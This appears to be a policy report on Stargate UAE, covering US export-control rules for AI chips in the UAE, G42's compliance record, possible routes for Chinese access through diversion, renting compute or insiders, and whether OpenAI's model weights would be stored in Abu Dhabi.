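The November conditions probably resemble those on earlier licences. G42's documents from 2024 list export-licence requirements including inspections, keeping records, monitoring computer security, refusing business with blacklisted parties and telling BIS about any failure to comply. Microsoft has described the safeguards on its own September 2025 licences as "updated and stringent", also without publishing them.

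### A published yardstick

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once published a full set of security requirements for overseas data centres, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule was meant to ensure that the weights of the most advanced American models were stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". The requirements, in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, applied to validated end users, the data-centre operators that BIS approved in advance.

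The security requirements never took effect in practice. Operators had until January 2026 to comply with the main security paragraphs, but BIS gave up enforcing the rule well before then. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026). The rescission that November also removed the legal category for advanced model weights, as Morrison Foerster reported. The requirements are still useful for showing what BIS once thought necessary.

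| Subject | 2025 requirements | What G42 has published |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Certified controls consistent with FedRAMP High | Controls aligned with the principles of the same catalogue |
| Outside audit | Every year, by an accredited assessor, with the result available to BIS | No named auditor and no results |
| Chip counts | Twice a year for each site, including chips lost, broken, moved or resold | Continuous tracking, planned |
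| Staff | No unescorted access for people who have worked for China's government, military or intelligence services | Screening, with no published criteria |
| Guards | Round-the-clock patrols, or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response | Physical access controls, without details |
| Failure to comply | The operator must tell BIS and could lose its status | No published penalty |

The Bureau of Industry and Security also set rules for what operators could do with the machines. They could run inference abroad, but outside the United States and its close allies they needed permission to train the most advanced models. They could store those models' weights in a country such as the UAE only if a company from the United States or a close ally owned or operated the building, and only on devices that no other organisation used. Oracle's role as an operator might have met the first of these storage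 conditions in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would not have met it alone.

The operator, its parent companies and their staff also had to be free of ties to foreign military and intelligence organisations. This could have been awkward for G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, though BIS's definitions were technical and might have accommodated a friendly state.

The 2025 requirements and G42's published system differ most in who checks compliance. G42 may well have guards and staff vetting that would meet the 2025 requirements. But under those requirements, BIS would have received a yearly certificate from an assessor with experience of FedRAMP High, and could have compared each chip count with the previous one. If G42 now gives BIS anything similar, neither has made the terms public.

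### What still binds a company that needs no licence

Since July 2026, G42, Core42, OpenAI and Oracle have been able to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The Federal Register notice sets no security standard for their data centres and requires no audits or chip counts.

The change may also have ended the conditions on chips that G42 already had. Section 750.7(i) of the export regulations generally releases companies from licence conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence. If it applies here, the November 2025 requirements lapsed on 10 July 2026, unless BIS had also put them in a separate agreement. BIS has not said publicly whether it did.

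Several other constraints remain:

| Constraint | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| General end-use rules | BIS, which has an export control officer in the UAE | Fines, prosecution or a ban on receiving American goods |
| May 2025 framework between the two governments | Unpublished | The US could slow or stop exports |
| Removal from the approved-entity list | BIS | New chips would need licences |
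| Expiry in April 2027, for G42 and Core42 only | The Commerce Department, consulting the State Department and the White House | New chips would need licences |
| Private contracts | The companies and any auditors they hire | Damages, or loss of models and cloud services |

The end-use rules are the firmest of these. They prohibit unlicensed exports for certain purposes, such as weapons programmes, and to certain users, and BIS wrote that being on the list does not override them. Skadden advises exporters to maintain full checks on restricted parties, end uses and sanctions, and to keep records. The November 2026 control on computing power for Chinese-owned companies also applies, including to chips whose use changes after delivery.

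But these rules concern who uses the chips and for what, so a company could obey all of them in a building with poor locks and no logs. The rules also mostly depend on what the parties to a transaction know, so BIS has to find out about a violation before it can punish one. In the UAE, BIS has to monitor all trade in sensitive American goods through one of the world's busiest shipping hubs, and counting servers is a small part of that job.

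The framework between the two governments may contain stronger terms. The UAE Embassy describes it as a benchmark for securing "AI models, semiconductors and data", but neither government has published inspection rights or a procedure for handling breaches. Under the 2025 requirements, an Emirati operator could have lost its status if either government ended the arrangement between them, but the July rule contains no such provision.

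BIS can remove a company from the list, but the rule gives no grounds or procedure for doing so. Removal would also be a poor response to a minor failure, such as a missing log or a badly vetted contractor. It would stop licence-free deliveries but leave the existing machines running. BIS would probably hesitate to remove Oracle or OpenAI, because the administration wants to encourage their overseas growth.

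The 2027 expiry gives BIS a better opportunity to examine G42. BIS wrote that it would consider the "compliance capabilities and track record" of companies that ask to join the list. It wrote this about Strategic Trade Authorization, the standing permission for other controlled goods, but it would presumably apply the same test to chips. The American companies and the Emirati government face no such review, because their approvals have no end date.

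The remaining check is the private contracts. OpenAI has an obvious reason to demand good security wherever it stores its own model weights, and it could refuse to send new models to a site it distrusted. But it has much less reason to investigate G42's other tenants or to report an embarrassing lapse to the US government.

### Is trusted status a reward or a concession?

Supporters of the July rule argue that the UAE earned it. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company had spent over two years building "a solid track record" with its American partners. The UAE Embassy points to older examples, including GlobalFoundries, an Emirati-backed company that makes classified chips for the US, and the two countries' agreement on civilian nuclear power. BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods.

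Other countries have less reason to cooperate with the US if it never rewards them for doing so. In 2024, Emirati officials complained to CSIS researchers that American rules kept changing and that nobody had told them how the UAE could earn better treatment. One official said this made the government hesitate to cut more of its technology ties with China.

The incentive argument is good, but the track record is less convincing. The first American chips for the campus had arrived in the UAE only by the end of May 2026, about six weeks before the rule took effect, so G42 had hardly any record there to judge. GlobalFoundries makes its classified chips in New York and Vermont, under American jurisdiction, whereas the campus is in the UAE. The nuclear comparison arguably favours the critics, because international inspectors visit Emirati reactors.

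BIS's published reasons also rest more on the alliance than on evidence about G42. They may be good reasons to help an ally, but they don't show that its data centres are secure. Besides the military cooperation against Iran, BIS cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran.

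Critics argue that the US gave up its best means of enforcement. G42 previously needed licences, so it had to satisfy BIS before receiving more chips, whereas now BIS has to notice a problem and then decide to act. G42 also has a commercial reason to loosen its controls. One of its executives told the CSIS researchers that compliance costs were driving customers to competitors with looser controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule's national security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

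The critics' case is weaker against G42 than against the other listed companies, since G42 must get through April 2027 and wants many more chips. It would be weaker still if BIS has obtained private commitments on security. But BIS had options between requiring licences and granting an almost unconditional exemption. When it imposed licence requirements on five other countries in November 2026, including Malaysia and Singapore, it exempted qualifying American-headquartered buyers on condition that exporters report the transactions. It could add a similar reporting duty to the UAE list, along with a yearly outside audit, and still let the chips in without a licence.

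## How Chinese companies or the Chinese state could gain access

Stargate UAE could weaken American controls on AI chips if someone took chips from the site to China, if a Chinese company rented computing time there, or if an employee or partner firm passed on access or technical knowledge.

How much China would gain from access depends partly on which chips it can already buy. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to its notice in the Federal Register. The law firm Pillsbury puts the limit for case-by-case review at a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000 per chip. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

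An H200 scores about 15,800, the same as an H100. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 is as powerful as two and a half H100s, which would give it a score of about 40,000. The more lenient policy doesn't cover chips that fast, so the Abu Dhabi site will hold chips that a Chinese company would struggle to import legally.

### Carrying chips away

A GB300 server is hard to steal. The rack weighs more than a tonne, draws about 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A thief would need help inside the building, a lorry, false export papers and a site in China with the power and cooling to run it.

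Chips that are not in use are easier targets, such as those in servers on their way from the port, spares in a storeroom and broken parts leaving for repair. In a cluster of 100,000, chips fail regularly, so an insider could record working ones as faulty and sell them. A dishonest owner could also order more chips than the site needs and resell the surplus, since the approved-entity list sets no limit on quantity.

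Ten stolen racks would hold 720 chips, with the computing power of about 1,800 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The ten racks could repeat that work in about two months. That much computing power would be valuable to a single company, but training the leading models of late 2026 takes far more. A hundred racks would matter more to China as a whole, and would make up about 7 per cent of the racks in the first two buildings.

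An inventory would show a loss of that size at once. The electricity meter would be less useful for detecting a small theft, because ten missing racks would reduce demand by only 1.4 megawatts out of 200, which ordinary changes in workload could hide. A check of serial numbers would detect either loss if it included spares and equipment under repair.

Large-scale diversion from the working halls therefore looks unlikely. David Sacks thought it was easy to prevent, and engineers from OpenAI and Oracle would notice if part of their cluster disappeared. Smugglers could also look for chips in less conspicuous places. The UAE was not among the five countries that the US government named in November 2026 as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but this is only weak evidence that the UAE is reliable, because chips sent there already needed a licence unless the recipient was on the approved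 list.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how diversion might work on a larger scale. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. According to press reports, one of its former executives helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that some of the chips "may have been sent to China".

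None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips. Neither article cites a criminal charge, a court finding or a chip that investigators traced to China. The evidence for the deals comes from press reports, and the onward shipments are only suspected. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News, but he was speaking about smuggling in general.

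The case is only an allegation, but it suggests that officials may not know where chips end up even when an order is very large. The reported $12 billion is more than one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

The two buyers are in different positions, though. G42's chips are supposed to go into a known building that OpenAI expects to use, and OpenAI would complain if they didn't arrive. G42 also wants to buy hundreds of thousands more chips, and selling a few thousand to China would put those purchases at risk. The two buyers are more alike when G42 or Core42 buys chips for other sites, where OpenAI has no reason to check that they arrive.

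### Renting chips over a network

A Chinese company could use the chips remotely. It would need an account, money and, if the operator refused Chinese customers, a front company with a convincing business. It could then upload its data, train a model and download the weights. Counting the racks would not detect this, because none would be missing. CSIS noted in its study of the UAE that computing power can reach the wrong user even when the hardware is secure.

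Customers who rent also don't have to run a data centre. One per cent of the first two buildings' computing capacity would provide about 2,500 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training in six or seven weeks.

But renting gives a Chinese user less control than theft would. The operator can cut off a tenant halfway through a training run, and the tenant has to put its data and new model on machines that Americans help to run. A commercial developer might accept these conditions, but the Chinese military probably wouldn't, at least for secret work. It could still use a model that a commercial developer had trained this way.

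The operator's records show which account used which servers and who paid. A young company with no products and a very large computing budget should attract attention, but the records may not show who really owns it, because an owner can hide behind nominees and holding companies in several countries. Login addresses don't reliably show where a user is either, since someone in China can connect through a server elsewhere.

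The likelihood of Chinese access to Stargate UAE depends mostly on who else can use it. If OpenAI takes the whole cluster, nobody else can rent a server there. ChatGPT users would have access to the model but not the chips, and a Chinese user would gain nothing from being served from Abu Dhabi instead of Texas. The risk is greater where Core42 rents machines to many customers, whether in parts of the campus or in G42's other data centres.

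### What American law says about renting

For years US law dealt mainly with who received chips. Since 17 November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. A company counts as Chinese-owned if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or Macau. The same rules apply to the other countries in group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo.

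If ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, set up a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, Nvidia would need a licence to sell it GB300 chips, even though the subsidiary would formally be an Emirati company. If ByteDance instead rented the same chips from an Emirati cloud company, the licence requirement would not clearly apply, because ByteDance would not receive any chips.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the 2023 requirement into another part of the regulations. Exporters asked whether BIS had abandoned the 2023 requirement too. BIS confirmed on 31 May, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it had not. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised exporters on its blog, CM Trade Law, to trace each customer's ultimate owners.

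The guidance left the gap on renting open. It allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had, "until further notice from BIS", as long as they otherwise obeyed the regulations.

Congress had been working on a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would prohibit foreign companies from using controlled technology through a cloud service without a licence, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House took up the bill on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record) and passed it that day by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in August.

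In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said China should not be able to "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy". A voluntary system would help when a cloud company already distrusted a customer, but it would do little if the company preferred not to look into its customers.

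### The November 2026 rule

The administration then acted without waiting for the Senate. On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, a type of rule that applies while the public can still comment on it. It took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not directly prohibit anyone from logging in to a computer. It controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It applies at three points:

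- **When a chip is sold.** The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide that computing power, whether directly or through a middleman. In the export regulations, knowing includes being aware of a high probability.
- **When a data centre changes its use.** If it takes on Chinese-owned customers after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder that had no part in the original sale.
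- **When a data centre already has such customers.** It has 90 days to obtain a licence, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027, or it may face restrictions on future exports.

BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows to its users. The exemption makes sense for TikTok or an online shop, but the same chips can train a language model, so an operator would have to check both who the tenant was and what it was running.

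The rule covers rentals above 12 million TPP, counted across data centres that share work over a network. That is about 760 H100s, or about 300 GB300s on Epoch AI's conversion, which would fill a little over four racks. The number of GB300s could be smaller, because the official formula may give each one a higher score. Either way, the threshold is about 0.3 per cent of the computing power planned for the first two buildings.

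The threshold is low for a campus of this size, but a tenant just under it could still repeat DeepSeek's V3 training in about five months. A tenant could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay under the limit at each one, though splitting a single training run between them would be slow and awkward.

The rule's legal basis may be weaker than the one the Remote Access Security Act would have provided. Congress gave BIS power over exports and transfers of goods, and BIS is treating a change of customer as a kind of transfer, even when the chips stay in the same rack. Morrison Foerster also considers the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals to Chinese-owned companies contestable.

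### Does it apply in the UAE?

The rule applies to data centres in the UAE, including those of companies on the approved-entity list. Under a second control in the same rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. This second control does not cover the UAE.

A separate control on renting covers data centres "wherever located". The arms embargo matters only for the country where the customer's owner has its headquarters, although Johnson described the control as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

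Approved status does not remove the requirement either. The requirement is in section 744.24 of the export regulations, and BIS wrote in the July notice that approval "does not overcome" the licence requirements in part 744. Core42 can therefore receive a thousand GB300s without a licence, but would need one before renting half of them to the Abu Dhabi subsidiary of a Chinese company. The same applies to OpenAI and Oracle, and to data centres in Norway and the United Kingdom.

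The Emirati government has its own reason to prevent evasion of US export controls. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by "downgrading the country’s status" in the export system. The UAE could then lose the better treatment it gained in July. That threat is a stronger incentive than a fine on one company, although Washington might hesitate to use it against an important ally.

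Front companies are still hard to detect. Data centres and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. G42's Regulated Technology Environment includes customer screening, but a front company that got past it would defeat the rule's purpose and leave BIS little to act on.

### Staff, suppliers and partner firms

The third route is to recruit someone who works at the site. More than 5,000 people were working there in December 2025, and a finished data centre still needs technicians, guards and contractors. A Chinese intelligence service would need only one person whose password or job gave them the necessary access, and could use money, pressure or an appeal to loyalty.

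Such a person could pass on network plans or the methods for running 100,000 liquid-cooled chips as one machine. That knowledge would be useful in China, which is building large clusters. An insider could also make it much easier to steal chips or rent them through a front company, by changing an inventory or approving the company's account. Model weights would be more valuable to steal, and protecting them requires different defences.

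Vetting and activity logs might expose an insider. But copying a document leaves the original in place, so an operator may never learn of the theft. Attempts to steal information are likely at any data centre this valuable, including those in the United States. The main extra concern in Abu Dhabi is the UAE's relationship with China, and G42's in particular.

G42 once had extensive ties to China. It held shares in ByteDance and in two former Huawei businesses, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor, and it ran Huawei equipment in its data centres. The table shows how G42 withdrew from these ties and what American politicians and officials alleged in the meantime.

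| Date | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | G42 sells its shares in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor | G42's account to CSIS. Its investment fund told the Financial Times in February 2024 that it had sold all its Chinese investments |
| November 2023 | The New York Times reports that American officials fear G42 could pass US technology to China | Unnamed officials |
| December 2023 | Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, tells the Financial Times that G42 cannot work with both sides | On the record |
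| January 2024 | Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House China committee, asks the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42 | Public letter. Its claims about G42 are allegations |
| July 2024 | Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, and Michael McCaul ask the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before its deal with Microsoft goes further | Public letter |
| July 2024 | Bloomberg reports that G42's Chinese investments have moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company | Press report |
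| By late 2024 | G42 scraps Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion | G42's figure. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had seen workers removing Huawei equipment |

The removal of the Huawei equipment is the most reassuring item, because somebody outside G42 saw it happen and it bears directly on data-centre security. The sum involved is less impressive than it sounds, since much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value, as one G42 representative admitted to the CSIS researchers.

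The sale of the shares is less convincing because Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate, so the investments may simply have moved between companies he oversees. CSIS points out that Lunate offers a fund holding shares in Alibaba and other Chinese companies, but this is weak evidence because ordinary investors around the world own similar funds. A small shareholding in ByteDance would not give ByteDance an account on G42's machines, so it matters mainly as a clue to whether G42's owner has really sided with the United States over China.

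CSIS found it odd that China did not publicly protest when G42 got rid of its Chinese equipment, and wondered whether the Chinese and Emirati governments had a private understanding. That is possible, but China might equally have decided that old servers were not worth a quarrel with a friendly government.

The most serious allegation is that, before the divestments, technology G42 supplied to Huawei helped the Chinese military extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times later reported this, citing US intelligence from 2022. G42 has denied it. Outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is, because the intelligence is secret and the officials cited are unnamed. The US government, which has access to the intelligence, has since approved G42's purchases and then exempted it from licences. Either officials found the evidence unpersuasive, or they thought that better controls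 and a closer alliance outweighed it.

G42's withdrawal also did not bind other Emirati companies. The state-owned telecoms company e& has continued to work with Huawei on its networks, and in February 2024 it signed an agreement with Huawei that mentions data centres. It also works with Microsoft and Amazon. CSIS noted that e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the company that is building Stargate UAE's data centres, but e& has since agreed to sell that stake.

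Sharing a supplier does not in itself leak information, and encryption would protect data crossing an e& cable. But engineers who service both companies' equipment pick up information, and Chinese firms have legitimate reasons to be in contact with them. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that they were separating from China only in AI and other sensitive technology. CSIS judged that China was putting significant pressure on the UAE to preserve Chinese influence there. Recruiting an insider looks like the most plausible way for a Chinese intelligence service to get something out of the site, though the gains might be modest.

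### Counting racks and tracing tenants

A common reply to Sacks's remark about counting server racks is that, although racks are easy to count, rented computing time is hard to trace. Both claims are roughly right but need some qualification.

Counting is feasible. The first two buildings have room for about 1,400 GB300 racks, so an inspector who spent a minute on each would finish in three working days. The inspector would also need to confirm that the racks contained working chips, and that the numbers matched Nvidia's sales records, because the count would miss any chips that disappeared before delivery. Software can read the serial numbers of all the installed chips, but somebody independent of the owner would need to run it.

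Tracing rented time is easier than the reply suggests, at least at a large scale. A tenant leaves a contract, payments and months of activity logs, whereas a thief tries to leave no record. The operator can measure the computing time exactly. It still has to establish who the tenant is, but few companies rent enough chips to train an advanced model. A customer renting one per cent of the first two buildings would be using about $76 million worth of equipment, at Epoch AI's projected cost. An operator can reasonably ask a customer renting that much for audited accounts and the names of its owners.

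Small tenants are harder to check because there are more of them, and a patient Chinese company could spread its work across many providers. It would probably avoid Abu Dhabi, since a less prominent cloud provider elsewhere is likely to check its customers less closely.

The counterargument is therefore strongest for a public cloud with many customers and weakest for a building with one tenant. If OpenAI is the only user of the first two buildings, the customers there are as easy to count as the racks. The rest of the 5-gigawatt campus will probably have a mix of tenants, some of whom will rent machines to others. BIS could ask the operators there to report the ultimate owner of every customer that rents more than four racks, including those that rent through another customer, and the list would still be fairly short.

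## Whether frontier model weights would be stored on the sites

OpenAI would have to store model weights in Abu Dhabi if it ran its models there to serve users in the Gulf, but not if it forwarded their questions to Texas. It already runs recent models on chips in the UAE, though probably not yet at Stargate UAE.

### Why running a model locally puts its weights there

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chips multiply numbers that represent the text so far by the model's weights, layer by layer. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but which weights they use changes from token to token, so the chips need quick access to all of them.

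The weights also need to be very close to the chips. A model with one trillion weights of one byte each would occupy one terabyte. This size is only a plausible assumption, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. A GB300 chip reads its own memory at about 8 terabytes a second, so 72 of them together can read the whole model in under two milliseconds. Fetching the same terabyte over a fast network link, at 400 gigabits a second, would take 20 seconds, and the chips might have to fetch it again for the next token.

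An operator copies the weights to the site once, keeps them on local storage and loads them into the chips' memory. The copy is in Abu Dhabi even if it is encrypted, though encryption may make it harder to steal.

If the site only forwards requests, the weights stay in the United States. A computer in Abu Dhabi sends the user's question there and relays the answer. The US east coast is about 11,000 kilometres away, and light in a fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip takes at least 0.11 seconds. Real cables take longer routes, so 0.2 seconds is a reasonable estimate.

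In principle, OpenAI could also split a model, keeping a few layers in the United States so that the Abu Dhabi site never held a complete copy. But then every token would require a round trip between Abu Dhabi and the United States. A 1,000-token answer would spend more than three minutes in transit, which few customers would accept.

### How many copies would fit

Nvidia advertises 288 gigabytes of memory for each GB300 chip, so a rack of 72 has about 20.7 terabytes. The first two buildings have power for 1,000 to 1,400 racks, depending on cooling.

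One rack has enough memory that it could hold 20 copies of the trillion-weight model, but the chips also need memory for the conversations they are handling. If each copy gets eight chips, a rack holds nine copies, and more than half of the chips' memory is free for conversations.

A model ten times larger would take up 10 terabytes, so a rack would hold one copy with about half its memory to spare. Even if OpenAI used only a quarter of the racks for this larger model, the site would hold at least 250 complete copies.

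The number of copies has little effect on how much OpenAI could lose, because a thief needs only one. By this arithmetic, a single rack is enough for a frontier model, so size is no obstacle to placing one abroad.

### What training there would add

Stargate UAE will be large enough to train advanced models. In 2025, US regulators chose 10^26 operations as the threshold for an advanced model. Epoch AI estimates that the site's first two buildings will have the computing power of 253,000 H100 chips. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the two buildings could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

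Training would bring more secrets to the site than inference would. During a run, developers regularly save the model's state in a checkpoint so that they can resume after a hardware failure. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per weight, because it includes a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that guide the next adjustment. A checkpoint of the trillion-weight model would therefore take about 12 terabytes. Some checkpoints would also be saved before the model had been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

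The machines would need the training code and data as well. A rival that stole these could learn how OpenAI prepares its data, which settings it uses and which methods it has found effective. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, but research methods can help a rival build its next several models.

Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Making the attempts is inference, and it can use much of the computing power. OpenAI could run the attempts in Abu Dhabi and adjust the weights in Texas. The training code could then stay in the United States, but Abu Dhabi would keep receiving updated weights of an unreleased model. A promise to use the site only for inference would therefore not keep such weights out of Abu Dhabi unless it also barred unreleased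 models.

### What OpenAI already runs in the UAE

In late 2025 OpenAI began letting business customers store their data in the UAE, but it did not yet promise to run the models there. OpenAI calls such a promise "inference residency" and at the time offered it only in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*. It added Europe in January 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

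The UAE followed later in 2026, when OpenAI began letting eligible businesses and universities have their prompts, files and conversations processed only on AI chips inside the country, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. At first they could use only GPT-5.2, although OpenAI already had the newer GPT-5.6 family, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

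OpenAI then narrowed the gap. By October it offered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, one member of the newer family, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. By late November it listed the GPT-5.6 family as available. Since the chips running these models are in the UAE, complete copies of their weights are almost certainly there too.

OpenAI does not name the data centre. It is unlikely to be Stargate UAE, where engineers were only starting to commission the first two buildings in December. A Microsoft site is more likely, because OpenAI's Emirati customers could already store their data in Microsoft's data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*. The article adds that OpenAI may use its own local infrastructure as demand grows, which would most likely be at Stargate UAE.

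GPT-5.6 was no longer at the frontier by late November, because OpenAI had released a newer generation of models. OpenAI did not list the newer models for the UAE, but it listed no such limit for Europe or the United States. The difference could be a deliberate security measure, but OpenAI might also have been short of suitable chips in the country or still testing the service. It has given no reason on the help page, and it is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

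### What the partners say Stargate UAE is for

In their launch statement, on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, the partners promise "low latency inferencing", meaning fast answers for users nearby. They don't mention training. Larry Ellison's promise to connect Emirati institutions to "the world's most advanced AI models" suggests that the newest models would be available. But OpenAI could meet the literal wording of that promise by forwarding requests to the United States.

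OpenAI also announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The site is much too large for that alone. The UAE has about 11 million people, so the 100,000 chips in the first two buildings would provide one for every 110 people. To use all the chips, OpenAI will need to serve users in other countries or run other work, which could include training.

OpenAI has published a short security policy for its partnerships with governments. One of the policy's three principles is to keep "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America", which suggests the largest training runs will stay there. But infrastructure means data centres, so OpenAI could follow this principle and still send copies of its best models abroad.

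The policy comes closest to addressing weights where it discusses new models. OpenAI writes that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments" and promises to evaluate risks before each deployment under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms from AI. It also promises that nobody will get access to its models or other intellectual property without its direct approval.

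OpenAI has promised to consider the matter each time, and will make the decision itself. Neither the policy nor the launch announcement commits it to keeping its newest weights in the United States, using Abu Dhabi only for inference, or telling the public which models it sends there.

The US government's early assurances did not address whether model weights would be stored in the UAE. Howard Lutnick promised that the operators would be American, and David Sacks wrote that the UAE would fund AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as its own, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. That funding would preserve America's share of the world's computing power, but it would not affect what OpenAI could lose from a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

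Anthropic took a harder line on the Gulf. In a July 2025 memo to staff, reported by Wired, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's opposition to large training clusters in the Middle East. Amodei thought they would give authoritarian governments too much power over a technology with great military value. The memo also explained why Anthropic would nevertheless seek investment from the Gulf.

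### Is it legal to send the weights?

As far as the published rules show, frontier model weights could be stored on the sites. The US government wrote a control on exports of model weights, but it never enforced the control and has now repealed it.

The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, and only if training had taken at least 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. That made sense, because a thief would gain little from a model weaker than one available for free.

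BIS extended the control to model weights produced in foreign data centres that used advanced chips made with American technology. It would have covered any advanced model trained at Stargate UAE.

Even so, OpenAI could have stored its weights in Abu Dhabi under the rule's licence exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI regulations, reproduces the exception, which let such companies receive controlled weights in most of the world without a licence if they stored them in a building that met part of BIS's published security requirements. OpenAI would have needed a licence to transfer the weights to G42.

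The control remained in law after BIS decided not to enforce the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined that decision in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

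For the next six months, exporters of advanced weights still faced some legal risk. BIS's public stance made prosecution look unlikely, but the government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

The repeal of November 2026 mostly ended the uncertainty by removing 4E091, the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster reported. BIS has not replaced it. The Federal Register notice of July 2026 lets OpenAI receive chips in the UAE without a licence and doesn't mention weights. The November rule on remote access covers computing power for Chinese-owned companies, so it doesn't apply when OpenAI runs its own model for an Emirati bank. General restrictions on weapons programmes and sanctioned countries remain, but they would not normally stop OpenAI from copying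 its weights to machines it uses in Abu Dhabi.

Forwarding requests to the United States raises even fewer legal problems. BIS has long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive any code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A future rule could therefore keep weights in the United States and still let people in the UAE use the models.

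### OpenAI's choices

OpenAI can make a different choice for each model and each customer. The table shows what the main options would cost it.

| Choice for Abu Dhabi | Delay for nearby users | Effect on revenue | Use of the chips | Secrets on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest models | Lowest | Highest | Full | Frontier weights |
| Older or smaller closed models | Lowest | Loses customers who need the best model | Full, if enough users accept them | Less valuable weights |
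| Open-weight models only | Lowest | Low, since competitors can offer the same models | Probably partial | No secret weights |
| Training | Not relevant | Indirect, through better models | Full | Weights, checkpoints, code and data |
| Forwarding requests to the US | About 0.2 seconds more | Loses customers whose data must stay in the country | Chips idle unless they have other work | No weights |

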